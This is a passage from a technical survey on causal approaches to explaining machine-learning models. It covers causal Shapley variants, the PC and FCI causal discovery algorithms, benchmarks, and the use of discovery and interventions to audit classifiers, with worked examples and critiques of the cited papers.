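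The cc-Shapley method was also tested on measurements of eight proteins, with the enzyme PKA as the target. Ordinary Shapley values were negative for some high readings of the proteins PKC and P38, while cc-Shapley values were closer to each protein's individual association with PKA. This is expected if colliders caused the difference, but nobody knows the correct scores for these data. The method requires the complete graph, assumes no hidden common causes, and fits two models for every feature in every context.

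### Disagreement when the graph is agreed

Knowing the true graph does not settle which scores to report. For the model f = x₂, with the case and the target as before, the methods give:

| Method | Axiom given up | Scores if X₁ → X₂ | Scores if X₂ → X₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | None | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Conditional SHAP | None | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Asymmetric Shapley | Symmetry | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
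| Causal Shapley | None | (½, ½) | (0, 1) |
| Shapley Flow, adding up outgoing arrows | Efficiency, except across cuts | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| DAG-SHAP | Symmetry | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| do-Shapley | None | (½, ½) | (0, 1) |
| cc-Shapley | Symmetry and efficiency | (½, ½) | (½, 1) |

When the model has interactions, the methods can even rank the features differently. Suppose the model is f = x₁x₂, X₁ causes X₂ as before, and X₁ has a variance of 1. For the case (1, 3), the prediction is 3 and the average prediction is 1, so the attributions to X₁ and X₂ must sum to 2. Causal Shapley gives (1½, ½), asymmetric Shapley gives (0, 2), and DAG-SHAP gives (⅔, 1⅓).

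These scores measure different quantities, so no experiment could show which is correct. An experiment could measure the effect of setting X₁ to 1, which changes the expected output of the model f = x₂ by 1. The causal Shapley value for X₁ is half of that, because it averages this effect with the zero effect of setting X₁ when X₂ is already set. Someone who knows the graph and the equations can compute the effect of a particular intervention directly, and that number is more useful for a practical decision than any of the scores.

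### Does indirect credit describe the model?

A programmer would object to giving X₁ any credit, since the program f = x₂ does not use it. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg reply that an analyst can choose where the model begins. X₁ should get no credit if the model begins at the input fields, but if the model also includes the process by which X₁ produces X₂, X₁ should get credit as an input to this larger system.

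The reply is sound, but the analyst has assumed some of the larger system's equations. If those equations are wrong, the explanation is wrong even when the program has been read correctly.

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg also argue that existing methods already make causal assumptions, and that their own method only makes those assumptions explicit. This argument applies to people who read marginal SHAP scores as effects in the world, but not to people who use the scores to describe the model.

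Even with a correct graph, a feature can get credit for influencing the model's output when it has no influence on the target. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* gives the example of a chain X → M → Y, where a model predicts M from X and Y. Y is an effect of M and cannot influence it. But because the model uses Y, causal Shapley still gives Y a score of 0.125 in a case where the prediction is 0.5 above average. Conditional SHAP gives it 0.194.

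### When the graph comes from data

Frye and colleagues say that machine learning practitioners very rarely know the full causal model, since datasets often have hundreds or thousands of features. They warn that wrong causal information would cancel the benefits of their method, and they want a specialist to check that information first. One precaution is to repeat the calculation with several graphs. Bucur cites a study of COVID-19 and social inequality that computed causal Shapley values with three plausible partial graphs.

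*Causal SHAP* estimates the causal graph from data. It runs the PC algorithm, which infers arrows from tests of independence, and then estimates the strength of each arrow by regression. To get the total strength Wᵢ of feature i, it multiplies the arrow strengths along each path from the feature to the target and adds up the products. It then computes Shapley values with the causal payoff, multiplies each by the feature's share of the total strength, |Wᵢ| / Σ|Wⱼ|, and rescales the results so that they add up to the prediction minus the average.

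The rescaling can reverse every sign. Suppose two features have causal Shapley values of +3 and −2, and their shares of the strength are 0.3 and 0.7. The prediction is then 1 above average. Multiplying each value by its share gives 0.9 and −1.4, which add up to −0.5. To make the total 1, the method multiplies both products by −2 and reports −1.8 and +2.8. With shares of 0.4 and 0.6, the products cancel and the scores are undefined. *Causal SHAP* states that its scores keep SHAP's consistency property, under which a feature's score must not fall when its contribution grows. Its proof covers the products before rescaling, but the property can fail afterwards.

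The main test used simulated data in which smoking and stress raise both coffee drinking and the risk of lung cancer. The PC algorithm recovered the correct graph, and Causal SHAP gave coffee a score of zero, compared with 1.95 from Kernel SHAP. Causal SHAP's scores for smoking and stress were the closest to the reference values, which were ordinary SHAP scores from a model without coffee. An analyst who trusted the graph could therefore have obtained the reference values by dropping coffee from the model.

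On two medical datasets with unknown causal graphs, the researchers added features to a model in order from highest score to lowest and measured how well the model separated patients with a disease from those without (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). For irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP reached 0.8594 and conditional SHAP 0.8589. For colorectal cancer, Causal SHAP reached 0.6271 and Kernel SHAP 0.6263. These differences are far smaller than the variation between runs. A proxy can also do as well as a cause in this test, as it can when features are scrambled.

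An error in the estimated graph carries over to the scores. In the two-variable example with a target of X₂ plus noise, the true graph X₁ → X₂ → Y gives both features a strength of 1, and Causal SHAP returns (½, ½). If the algorithm misses the link between X₁ and X₂ or reverses it, X₁ has no directed path to Y, so its score becomes exactly zero and the rescaling shifts its credit to X₂.

The bowel data had 31 features and only 294 patients for training, and an independence test can easily miss a weak link with so few patients. A score of zero may therefore mean either that a feature has no effect or that a test missed it, and the chart looks the same in both cases.

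## How causal discovery infers arrows from data

Causal SHAP got its arrows from the PC algorithm, one of the oldest methods of causal discovery. Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published it in 1991 and named it after their first initials. PC uses whether two variables are independent and what an analyst must hold fixed to make them so, which SHAP does not consider. Colliders produce a different pattern of independences from chains and confounders, and the algorithm infers the graph from that pattern.

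### The PC algorithm by hand

Suppose rain (A) and melting snow (B) both raise a river (C), and the river's level determines how much water gets into nearby cellars (D). On suitable scales:

C := A + B + noise

D := C + noise

Rain, snowmelt and the two noise terms are independent and normal, each with variance 1. An analyst has the four columns of data but not the equations. For each pair, she computes the correlation and the *partial correlation*, which is the correlation that remains after she removes what a third variable predicts about both. For normal variables, a partial correlation of zero means the two are independent once the third is held fixed.

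| Pair | Correlation | Partial correlation, river level held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Rain and snowmelt | 0 | −0.5 |
| Rain and cellar water | 0.5 | 0 |
| Snowmelt and cellar water | 0.5 | 0 |

The river level stays associated with each of the other three variables, whatever she holds fixed. PC then proceeds as follows.

1. Link every pair of variables, which makes six links.
2. Remove the link between any two variables that are independent. This removes A–B.
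3. Remove the link between any two variables that become independent when a third is held fixed, and record the third. This removes A–D and B–D, with C recorded for both. (With more variables, PC goes on to hold two fixed at once, then three, and so on.)
4. Find two unlinked variables that both link to a third. If holding the third fixed was not what separated them, it is a collider, so draw A → C ← B.
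5. Direct the remaining links so that no new collider appears. This gives C → D.

Step 4 works because rain and snowmelt, like the flat battery and the empty tank, are independent until the analyst holds their common effect fixed. In step 5, an arrow from cellar water (D) to the river (C) would make the river a collider between rain and cellar water, which would then be independent when the river is not held fixed. Their correlation is 0.5, so the arrow must run from C to D.

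*Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) uses the same graph to explain the algorithm. Attributions would not have recovered that graph. The best prediction of the river level from the other three variables is (A + B + D)/2, so rain, which raises the river, has the same coefficient as cellar water, which comes from the river.

### Graphs that fit equally well

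Without the snowmelt column, the only independence left is between rain and cellar water when the river level is held fixed. Three graphs imply exactly that:

rain → river → cellars

rain ← river → cellars

rain ← river ← cellars

PC returns two links without arrowheads. Everyone knows that cellars do not cause rain, but that knowledge does not come from the data.

Graphs that imply the same independences are *Markov equivalent*. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) explains that equivalent graphs have the same links and the same colliders between unlinked causes, so PC can draw only the arrows that all of them share. With only two variables, such as exercise and cheerfulness, PC can never determine the arrow's direction because there is no third variable to help. A chain of 50 variables without colliders could be any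 of 50 equivalent graphs, one for each possible starting variable.

### What PC assumes

PC finds the right set of equivalent graphs if its independence tests make no errors and four assumptions hold.

- *The Markov condition.* Once its direct causes are held fixed, a variable is independent of everything it does not affect. This can fail when the cases are successive years. The price of bread and the sea level may both rise for a century for unrelated reasons, and PC would link them.
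- *Faithfulness.* Every independence in the data reflects the graph and does not come from effects that happen to cancel.
- *No hidden common causes.* If nobody records air pressure, PC links the barometer to the storm.
- *No cycles.* Debt can lead to missed payments, and the penalty fees add to the debt. PC can draw only one of those two arrows. Glymour and colleagues describe a reanalysis of a well-known set of protein measurements that found several such loops.

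Faithfulness is the hardest of these to judge. Suppose exercise takes off weight but also makes people eat more, and the extra food puts the weight back on:

food := exercise + noise

weight := food − exercise + noise

If we substitute the first equation into the second, exercise drops out, so exercise and weight are independent. PC therefore removes the link between them. Because they are independent without holding food fixed, PC draws exercise → food ← weight. The second arrow is backwards, and the direct effect of exercise on weight is missing. More data would not help, because the independence test results were all correct.

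An exact cancellation like this would be a remarkable coincidence. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) point out in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* that near-cancellations are a bigger problem, because a finite sample cannot distinguish them from exact ones. Near-cancellations can be surprisingly common in linear models with normal noise, and they become more common as graphs gain variables and arrows. Faithfulness cannot be tested, and even when it holds, no sample size guarantees a low risk of error for every possible system without further assumptions.

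### Hidden causes and the FCI algorithm

The FCI algorithm (fast causal inference) drops the assumption that there are no hidden common causes. It starts like PC, runs additional tests that allow for hidden variables, and uses more kinds of arrow. Imagine records from many houses, each with a barometer on the wall, in which nobody noted the air pressure:

height of barometer → reading ← air pressure → storm damage ← age of roof

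The height of the barometer is independent of the damage, and the age of the roof is independent of the reading. By PC's collider rule, the link between reading and damage needs an arrowhead at the reading, because the reading is a collider between height and damage. It also needs one at the damage, because the damage is a collider between reading and roof age. PC has no way to draw both. FCI draws a double-headed arrow, which correctly indicates a hidden common cause:

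height o→ reading ↔ damage ←o age of roof

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X → Y | X causes Y, directly or through other variables |
| X ↔ Y | A hidden common cause affects both, and neither causes the other |
| X o→ Y | Y does not cause X; X may cause Y, a hidden cause may affect both, or both may be true |
| X o–o Y | The independences leave both ends open |

In the river example, FCI keeps the arrow from the river to the cellars. If those two had a hidden common cause, rain and cellar water would have been associated when the river level was held fixed, and they were not. The other two links become rain o→ river and snowmelt o→ river. PC could draw full arrows there only by assuming that nothing was hidden, and Glymour and colleagues note that no method based on independences alone could resolve them. Sani and colleagues chose FCI for graphs that include a model's predictions because it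 allows for hidden causes. FCI is much slower than PC, and it still depends on faithfulness and reliable tests.

### Using noise and experiments to settle the rest

The die-and-coin example showed that prediction errors can reveal causal direction when variables are not normally distributed. The LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) family of methods applies this idea to whole graphs. One version, DirectLiNGAM, looks for a variable that can predict all the others with errors independent of it, and puts that variable first in the causal order. It then removes that variable's influence from the rest and repeats the search. If rain and the noise terms were not normal, this method could find the direction of the arrows in the chain from rain to cellars without the snowmelt column.

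LiNGAM assumes linear effects and non-normal noise. Glymour and colleagues defend the second assumption with Cramér's theorem that a sum of independent variables is exactly normal only if every one of them is. Exact normality should therefore be rare when effects are linear. However, the closer the noise is to normal, the harder the causal direction is to detect. In simulations by Kugler and colleagues with 1,000 cases each, DirectLiNGAM failed when the noise was nearly normal.

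An experiment can distinguish the three equivalent graphs. Suppose engineers raise the river by opening a dam at random times. If only the cellar water responds, the first graph is right. If the rain and the cellar water both respond, the river is a common cause. If only the rain responds, the third graph is right.

### Benchmarks that a sorting rule can solve

Researchers rarely know the true causal graph of a real system, so they mostly test discovery algorithms on simulated data. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found that the variables' variances reveal the causal order in many of these simulations. In the river example, the variances of A, B, C and D are 1, 1, 3 and 4. Variance grows along the arrows because each effect inherits the variation of its causes and adds noise. Sorting the variables by variance therefore gives a correct causal order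 without any independence tests.

In simulations with commonly used settings, the variable at the end of a causal path had higher variance than the one at the start in more than 94% of paths, on average. Reisach and colleagues built a deliberately simple method that sorts the variables by variance and then regresses each one on those before it. It performed as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM, two respected algorithms that search for a graph by continuous optimization. When they rescaled all variables to the same variance, NOTEARS did far worse. PC does not have this weakness because its test results do not depend on the variables' units.

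Variance is a poor guide to causal order in real data because it depends on the unit of measurement. Recording the cellar water in metres instead of centimetres would divide its variance by 10,000. In the protein measurements, variance agreed with the accepted causal order for 57% of paths, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Benchmarks can favour a method in other ways. Kugler and colleagues compared DirectLiNGAM with FLOP. FLOP finds only a set of equivalent graphs, so they had it pick one at random. The data met DirectLiNGAM's assumptions, yet FLOP was more accurate on randomly generated graphs, because these have so few equivalents that a random pick loses little accuracy. DirectLiNGAM did better on chains of 50 variables. Kugler and colleagues suspect that no benchmark can be neutral. Rescaling the variables, for instance, removes the clue in the variances but also pushes the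 simulated systems closer to violations of faithfulness.

### Accuracy on known graphs and real data

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArena*, compared 18 methods on 1,200 systems with known graphs. Of these, 1,000 are random simulations, 100 imitate practical processes such as a household's response to wildfire smoke, and 100 use scientific formulas. The score is F1, which combines the share of drawn arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found, and equals 1 for a perfect graph. The control method puts the variables in random order and regresses each on those before it. These are the scores with 1,000 non-experimental cases per system:

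| Method | Random simulations | Practical processes | Scientific formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-order control | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| GIES | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

PC barely beat the control on F1, though it drew far fewer false arrows. On the practical processes, it averaged 34 missing, extra or reversed arrows per graph, compared with 93 for the control. But the true graphs for those processes have 25 to 67 arrows, so a graph with no arrows would have had only 25 to 67 errors.

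GIES searches for the graph that best fits the data, with a penalty for each arrow. The last three methods in the table are neural networks pretrained on many systems with known graphs. Li and colleagues warn that such networks may score well partly because the test systems resemble their training data.

The ranking changed on 13 real datasets with published graphs. CDFM came first with 0.39 and TabCausal second with 0.34, while FoundCause fell to 0.21. Nobody has independently verified the published graphs, so some of the apparent errors may be correct arrows. *CDFM* (2026), the paper that introduced the method, reports strong results on a light tunnel, a laboratory device whose causal links are known from experiments.

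Experimental data helped less than one might expect. When Li and colleagues replaced 200 of the 1,000 cases with experimental ones, the F1 score of GIES on the scientific formulas rose from 0.47 to 0.52. The score of IGSP, which is also designed to use experiments but needs many cases for each intervention to run its tests, fell from 0.21 to 0.16.

*How PC-based Methods Err* (Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies from the same year. In one, several algorithms did poorly on physical test devices. In the other, an algorithm related to PC missed key causes of floods even with very large samples. The paper also proposes comparing the graph PC returns with the independence tests it ran along the way, a check that does not require the true graph. On a standard dataset of car specifications, about 8% of the tests contradicted the graph, so either some tests were wrong or the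 data violate PC's assumptions. PC's usual output does not reveal either problem.

Causal discovery has also had successes. Glymour and colleagues describe a search for genes that affect when thale cress flowers, using data on 21,326 genes from only 47 plant samples. The researchers ran PC on many random halves of the data, estimated each gene's effect under every equivalent graph, and ranked the genes by their smallest estimated effect. Of the top 25 genes, five were already known to affect flowering time. The researchers could test nine of the others in mutant plants, and four of those affected it. Choosing genes at random would presumably have done much worse, but the researchers still needed the experiments to tell the four from the other five.

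### Sample size and the test threshold

For numerical data, PC usually decides whether two variables are independent with Fisher's z test. If r is the correlation or partial correlation, n the number of cases and k the number of variables held fixed, the test computes

z = √(n − k − 3) × artanh(r)

At the common 5% threshold, PC keeps the link if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Faltenbacher and colleagues give an example with weak effects:

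Y := 0.2X + noise

Z := 0.2Y + noise

If X and the noise terms have variance 1, the correlation between X and Z is 0.039. With 1,000 cases, the test's z-statistic averages about 1.2, and the test misses the association roughly three times in four. When it does, PC removes the link between X and Z without holding Y fixed, so it draws X → Y ← Z, with the arrow between Y and Z backwards. The results of all the tests it has run are consistent with this wrong graph, so the consistency check would not catch the error. With 10,000 cases, the z-statistic averages 3.9 and the test rarely misses the association.

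A stricter threshold makes this error more likely. At 1%, the test would miss the association about nine times in ten. A looser threshold leaves more unrelated variables linked. Averin and colleagues explain that wrongly removing a link can do more damage than wrongly keeping one, because PC uses the record of what separated each pair to find colliders, and those colliders then determine other arrows. *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* also explains that a single wrong test can affect the whole graph. The original PC can also return a different graph if someone reorders the columns, which a later version, PC-stable, corrects.

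Errors remain even with large samples. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, FoundCause's F1 score on simulated 30-variable graphs rose from 0.43 with 100 cases to 0.64 with 1,000, but only to 0.66 with 10,000. LiNGAM and NOTEARS barely improved.

### Mixing numbers and categories

Many datasets mix numbers, such as age, with categories, such as occupation. Analysts often sort the numbers into ranges to use tests for categories, but this can create false links. If the records give air pressure only as "high" or "low", the barometer still helps to predict storms among the low-pressure days, because it shows how low the pressure was. PC would keep a link between barometer and storm even though air pressure is in the data.

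Tests for categorical data also need many more cases as more variables are held fixed. Holding ten yes-or-no variables fixed splits the data into 1,024 groups, so a study of 1,000 patients has fewer than one patient per group on average.

Turning categories into numbers causes a different problem. The passengers of the *Titanic* boarded at three ports, which an analyst can record in three columns of 0s and 1s, one for each port. Each passenger has a 1 in exactly one column, so any two columns determine the third, and the matrix calculation behind Fisher's test fails. Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2026), in *Causal Discovery for Explainable AI*, avoid this by running FCI twice, once without the first category of each variable and once without the last, and merging the two graphs. They call this majority voting, but they keep any link that appears in either graph, so a false link from just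 one run stays in the merged graph.

No one knows the true causal graph for the *Titanic* data, so Salgado and colleagues checked that the features central to their graph (sex, ticket class and age) also ranked highest in a SHAP chart. But a proxy for a cause could rank highly too. They had also instructed the algorithm that survival could not affect any other variable, so the data did not determine the direction of the arrows into survival.

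## Causal discovery used to explain a model's predictions

The discovery algorithms described so far infer how variables in the world affect one another. To explain a model, an analyst can add its predictions to the data as a variable and see which features have arrows into it in the resulting graph. Sani and colleagues proposed this for models that classify images. SHAP and LIME usually explain such models by scoring pixels or patches of pixels, but a doctor examining a chest image wants to know whether the model responded to fluid around the lung.

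### Treating the prediction as a variable

The method uses an existing algorithm, FCI, and works as follows.

1. Take a trained model and a set of images.
2. Choose features that people understand and could in principle change, such as the shape of a bird's wing, and label each image with them.
3. Record the model's prediction for each image.
4. Run FCI on the features and the predictions, with the rule that a prediction cannot cause a feature.
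5. Read the edge between each feature and the prediction.

The rule is safe because classifying a photograph does not change the bird in it. A plain arrow into the prediction marks a definite cause, a double-headed arrow marks a hidden common cause, and o→ could mean either.

The analyst does not have to run the model or see its code, so an outside auditor could apply the method to a company's recorded predictions. However, the network computes its output from pixels rather than from high-level features such as wing shape. Sani and colleagues assume that a simpler function of such features, plus noise, approximates the network, and they allow that the analyst may have recorded only some of the features.

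They use a simulation to show what happens when an important feature is missing. In the original version, each of 5,000 black-and-white images may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, a circle and a rectangle. An imaginary research subject responds to some images, and only circles and vertical bars affect the response:

horizontal bar → rectangle ← circle → response ← vertical bar

The two kinds of bar also tend not to appear together. Sani and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the response from the pixels, and it was right 81% of the time, which is about the best any model could do because the response is partly random.

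They then left the circle off the list of features. Rectangles remain associated with the network's predictions, because circles make both rectangles and responses more likely. SHAP would probably give rectangles credit in a model trained on the three remaining features, since a rectangle is a clue to a circle. FCI instead returned

rectangle ↔ prediction

vertical bar o→ prediction

As with the barometer and the storm damage, FCI finds a collider at each end of the double-headed arrow. The rectangle is a collider between the horizontal bar and the prediction, and the prediction is a collider between the vertical bar and the rectangle. The graph therefore correctly shows that rectangles do not affect the prediction and that a cause is missing from the list. In the 2025 version of the paper, triangles replace the rectangles and the missing cause is the horizontal bar.

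FCI was less informative about the vertical bar. The bar is a cause of the network's prediction, but FCI's mark, o→, would also be correct if a hidden feature produced the whole association. Drawing a vertical bar on some of the images and running the network again would show whether the bar itself affects the prediction.

### Birds and chest X-rays

To test on real images, Sani and colleagues started with 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird, each labelled with 312 yes-or-no attributes. They merged the kinds into nine groups, kept 3,538 photographs so that the groups were roughly equal in size, and combined the attributes into 26 features. Their network put 86.6% of the test photographs in the right group. They ran FCI on 50 random resamples of the data and counted how often each feature had a → or o→ edge into the prediction. Such edges appeared most often for wing shape and wing pattern,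 and often for tail shape too.

Their second study used 120 chest X-rays with pneumonia and 119 from patients whose radiology reports listed no findings. The network diagnosed about 75% of the test images correctly. The features were seven findings taken from the reports, and three of these findings were stable possible causes of the predictions over 100 resamples: atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration (abnormal material in the lung) and effusion (fluid around the lung). Sani and colleagues found this reassuring because all three are relevant to pneumonia, though they say they have no expertise in lungs or birds.

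These results are weaker evidence of causes than they may seem, because the counts combine → with o→. A feature could have o→ in every resample and still have no effect on the prediction. The choice of X-rays is also a problem, because patients with no reported findings have none of the seven features, so any finding identifies a pneumonia image. If the network recognized sick lungs by some unlabelled sign, its predictions would still be associated with the findings. FCI can in principle detect a hidden cause like this, but its tests have little statistical power with only 239 images.

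Sani and colleagues also applied LIME and SHAP to the two networks. Both methods highlighted the bird's body or large areas of the lungs. Wing shape and wing pattern occupy the same pixels, so a highlighted wing does not show which one the network uses. Sani and colleagues concluded that both methods were largely uninformative for these tasks.

The comparison was uneven because FCI received human labels and the other methods received pixels. The 2025 version acknowledges that the ability to separate overlapping features comes from the labels. An analyst could train a second model to predict the network's output from the 26 bird features, and SHAP would then give wing shape and wing pattern separate scores too. FCI's real advantage is that it tries to distinguish causes of the prediction from features that are merely associated with it.

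### Graphs that leave out the model

Salgado and colleagues argue for causal discovery by listing three limits of SHAP and partial dependence plots. They write that these methods capture associations instead of causes. This is right about the target, but marginal SHAP does measure causal effects on the model's output. They also write that the methods treat features as independent units and so miss interactions and mediators. This is partly right, because SHAP includes interactions in its scores but does not show which features are mediators. Finally, they are right that the methods do not show whether feature A causes B or B causes A.

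Their remedy does not fully follow from these limits. They want to explain the decisions of machine-learning models, but they run FCI on the features of 891 *Titanic* passengers and on whether each passenger survived, so the graph includes no model's output. They also trained a random forest, which was 84% accurate, but used it only for comparison. Replacing the forest with a model that ignored passengers' sex would not change the graph. To explain the forest, they would have to replace the survival column with the forest's predictions, as Sani and colleagues do.

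The result is better understood as a graph of the shipwreck, in which the fare lies between ticket class and survival. The rule that survival cannot affect the other variables is reasonable, because nobody's age or ticket depended on surviving, but it rules out only reverse causation. A cabin's position, which is not among the features, may have affected both the fare and the passenger's chance of reaching a lifeboat. If so, paying more for the same cabin would not have helped.

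Salgado and colleagues also label each link "supportive" or "opposing" according to the sign of the correlation between the two variables it connects. A correlation can have the opposite sign from the causal effect, as it did for discounts in the subscriber simulation.

Salgado and colleagues mainly check their graph by comparing it with a SHAP chart and a decision tree, which contradicts their own argument. If SHAP captures only associations, agreement with it shows only that sex, class and age are associated with survival. The check could even count against a correct graph. In the subscriber simulation, for example, the correct graph would disagree with SHAP because ad spending has no effect but ranks near the top in SHAP. Salgado and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their method on data with a known graph. Their graph does offer hypotheses that a list of scores cannot express,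 such as that ticket class affects survival partly through the fare.

In *A Comparison of Causal Discovery and Explainable AI (XAI) for Image Datasets*, Rawal, Raglin and colleagues make the same substitution. They trained a network to tell tigers from zebras, using 500 images of each, and explained its predictions with LIME. The heat maps highlighted the animal's head, pattern, colour and fur. They also ran the PC causal discovery algorithm on 17 attributes and the animal's name, and found that 11 attributes, including diet, habitat and strength, were directly linked to the name.

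They count LIME's inability to show diet or strength in its heat maps as a limitation. But LIME correctly omits diet, because the network's only input is pixels, and a tiger's diet cannot affect the output unless it changes how the tiger looks. Diet does not cause the animal's species either, since feeding a tiger grass would not turn it into a zebra. Any causal arrow between the two runs from species to diet.

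### Concepts named by crowd workers

*CHIME* (Biswas, Corti and colleagues, 2022) explains a network's predictions using features that people identify. SmoothGrad highlights the pixels that most influence the network, and crowd workers name the objects, colours and shapes they see there. The 58 workers produced 565 annotations of 275 images. Biswas and colleagues then build a causal graph of these concepts and use linear regression to estimate each concept's effect on the prediction. Because workers name what they see in the highlighted pixels, the method can easily miss a concept that SmoothGrad does not highlight.

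They compare two ways of building the graph. "Template-based causal discovery" always uses the same arrows, from an object to its colour, its shape and the prediction, and from colour and shape to the prediction. Despite the name, the researchers supply these arrows rather than inferring them from data. The other method does infer a direction for each pair of concepts from the data, but it uses only two variables at a time, so it cannot determine whether a third explains their association.

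To see whether CHIME could find a known bias, they trained networks on photographs of kitchen utensils in which the background colour gave away the class. Cutlery had a black background, fish slices a green one and teaspoons a yellow one. With the template and a network called Inception V3, the results were mixed:

- For cutlery, black was among the five strongest concepts.
- For teaspoons, yellow was among the five, but green ranked higher.
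- For fish slices, green was missing. Blue came second, probably because the researchers had added a few images with blue backgrounds as noise.

Other tests gave results close to chance. If the strongest concepts are real causes, the network should classify images containing them more accurately than images containing the weakest concepts. This was true in 38% to 57% of cases on average, depending on the network and the graph. Biswas and colleagues also collected new images that showed each class's strongest concepts. The networks' top prediction was the expected class for 34% to 41% of these images, and the expected class was among their top two predictions for 68% to 74%. With three classes, guessing would give 33% and 67%.

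Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may not describe a neural network and that the workers' concepts may not be the ones the network uses. The bird concepts may also differ from the ones the network uses, since nobody labelled the lighting or the background. Cheng and colleagues mention another method, CMIC, which ranks concepts by discovering their causal relations, but it can also rank only the concepts it is given.

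### When one variable fixes another

A trained model normally gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. This can violate faithfulness, on which PC and FCI both rely. Li, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations*, and *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) explain the problem with a chain of three variables in which the first fixes the second exactly. For example, suppose a bank's program approves everyone who earns more than 3,000 a month, and the data also include yearly income:

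yearly income → monthly income → decision

Monthly income cannot vary among applicants with the same yearly income, so within that group it is independent of the decision, and PC removes the link between monthly income and the decision. PC also removes the link between yearly income and the decision, because the decision cannot vary among applicants with the same monthly income. The finished graph shows no cause of the decision, although the decision depends entirely on income. FCI begins with the same kind of tests and removes the same links.

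Deterministic relations do not always violate faithfulness, although Li, Dai and colleagues state that they do. Suppose the program approves applicants who have both a steady job and low debt, and the two are independent. The inputs fix the decision exactly, but PC still finds the right graph, with an arrow from each input to the decision. Faithfulness fails when one recorded variable fixes another that has effects of its own, as yearly income does here, or when an input can be calculated from the output. For example, if a program's score is half the applicant's income, applicants with the same score all have the same income, so PC will remove a true link between education and income.

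*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) adds "exclusive or" relations to the list of violations. An example is the model that detects whether two coin flips differ. Each flip alone is independent of the output, so PC removes both links in its first round of tests, leaving neither input connected to the output. SHAP does better here because it gives both flips a nonzero score.

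Sani and colleagues largely avoid this problem. Their labels describe an image only roughly, so the labels do not determine the network's prediction, and they exclude features that determine one another. The problem is more serious for tables, where the features in the graph are usually the model's own inputs. Li, Dai and colleagues offer an algorithm that first looks for groups of variables with exact relations, then treats them separately. It assumes no hidden common causes, so it cannot simply replace FCI.

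### Changing the inputs directly

It is much easier to find which inputs directly cause a model's prediction than to find causes in the world. In *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models*, Chen and Bhatia (2024) point out that a prediction cannot affect the inputs, and that no hidden cause can affect both an input and the prediction, because the prediction depends only on the inputs. They prove that an input is a direct cause exactly when it remains associated with the prediction after all the other inputs are held fixed. The test works even for the two coin flips, since each one determines the output once the other is known.

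The theorem requires that every combination of inputs can occur in the data. Yearly and monthly income fail this condition, because one never changes without the other. Even when the condition holds, the test can require an enormous dataset, since 100 yes-or-no variables have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Chen and Bhatia therefore propose faster algorithms, which need further assumptions.

Someone who can run the program can choose which combinations of inputs to test, rather than waiting for them to appear in the data. She can enter a new monthly income, leave the yearly income as it was, and see the decision change. The program will process this record even though no real applicant has one like it.

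*A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* treats each input like a medical treatment and estimates its average effect on the output from recorded cases, using statistical methods designed for patients. The paper assumes that there are no unmeasured confounders. This is a strong assumption in medicine, but it holds for a program if the analyst has recorded every input. The method could therefore be useful for analysing a log of past decisions. However, the paper also assumes that the analyst can run the model on any input and observe the output. With that access, it is simpler to run experiments.

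Other methods start from the idea that the causal graph of a classifier is already known. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) treats a classifier as a causal model with two levels, inputs and output, and assumes that the inputs do not affect one another. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, use a formal definition of what caused a particular event to find small parts of an image that explain its label. They report that their tool produced smaller explanations than the other tools they tested. (It is called ReX, like the unrelated discovery method of Renero and colleagues.)

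Experiments can also show how high-level features affect a model's predictions, if someone can edit those features. Sani and colleagues describe a study of a commercial network that diagnoses skin cancer. In it, Winkler and colleagues compared images of the same skin with and without violet markings and found that the markings greatly affected how likely the network was to classify a mole as cancerous.

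Their other example is Google's image-labelling service, which gave the label "gun" to an image of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer. When someone crudely recoloured the skin beige, the label changed to "monocular". This suggests that skin colour affected the label, but it is only one image, and the edit may have changed more than the colour. Woodward's conditions require that an intervention on skin colour not affect the label by another route, such as a visible patch of paint. An auditor could test whether the patch itself affects the label by painting similar patches elsewhere in the image, or by recolouring the dark skin in a slightly different dark shade.

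### Scoring explanations against known interventions

The benchmark CEBaB, by Abraham and colleagues, uses such edits to test explanations of language models. It contains restaurant reviews that people rewrote to change one concept, such as the quality of the food, and treats the resulting change in a model's output as the correct answer. Many popular explanation methods did no better on CEBaB than a simple comparison of reviews with similar concepts.

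Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, argue that human rewriting only approximates an intervention. They instead generate the texts from a causal graph, so that they can intervene on the process that produces them. One of their three datasets consists of job applicants' personal statements. They change an applicant's gender as follows.

1. Keep the applicant's random noise terms, personal background and the outline of the statement the same.
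2. Set gender to the new value.
3. Recompute every concept that gender affects in the graph, such as education and work experience.
4. Have the language model GPT-4o write the statement again from the new values, with randomness switched off.

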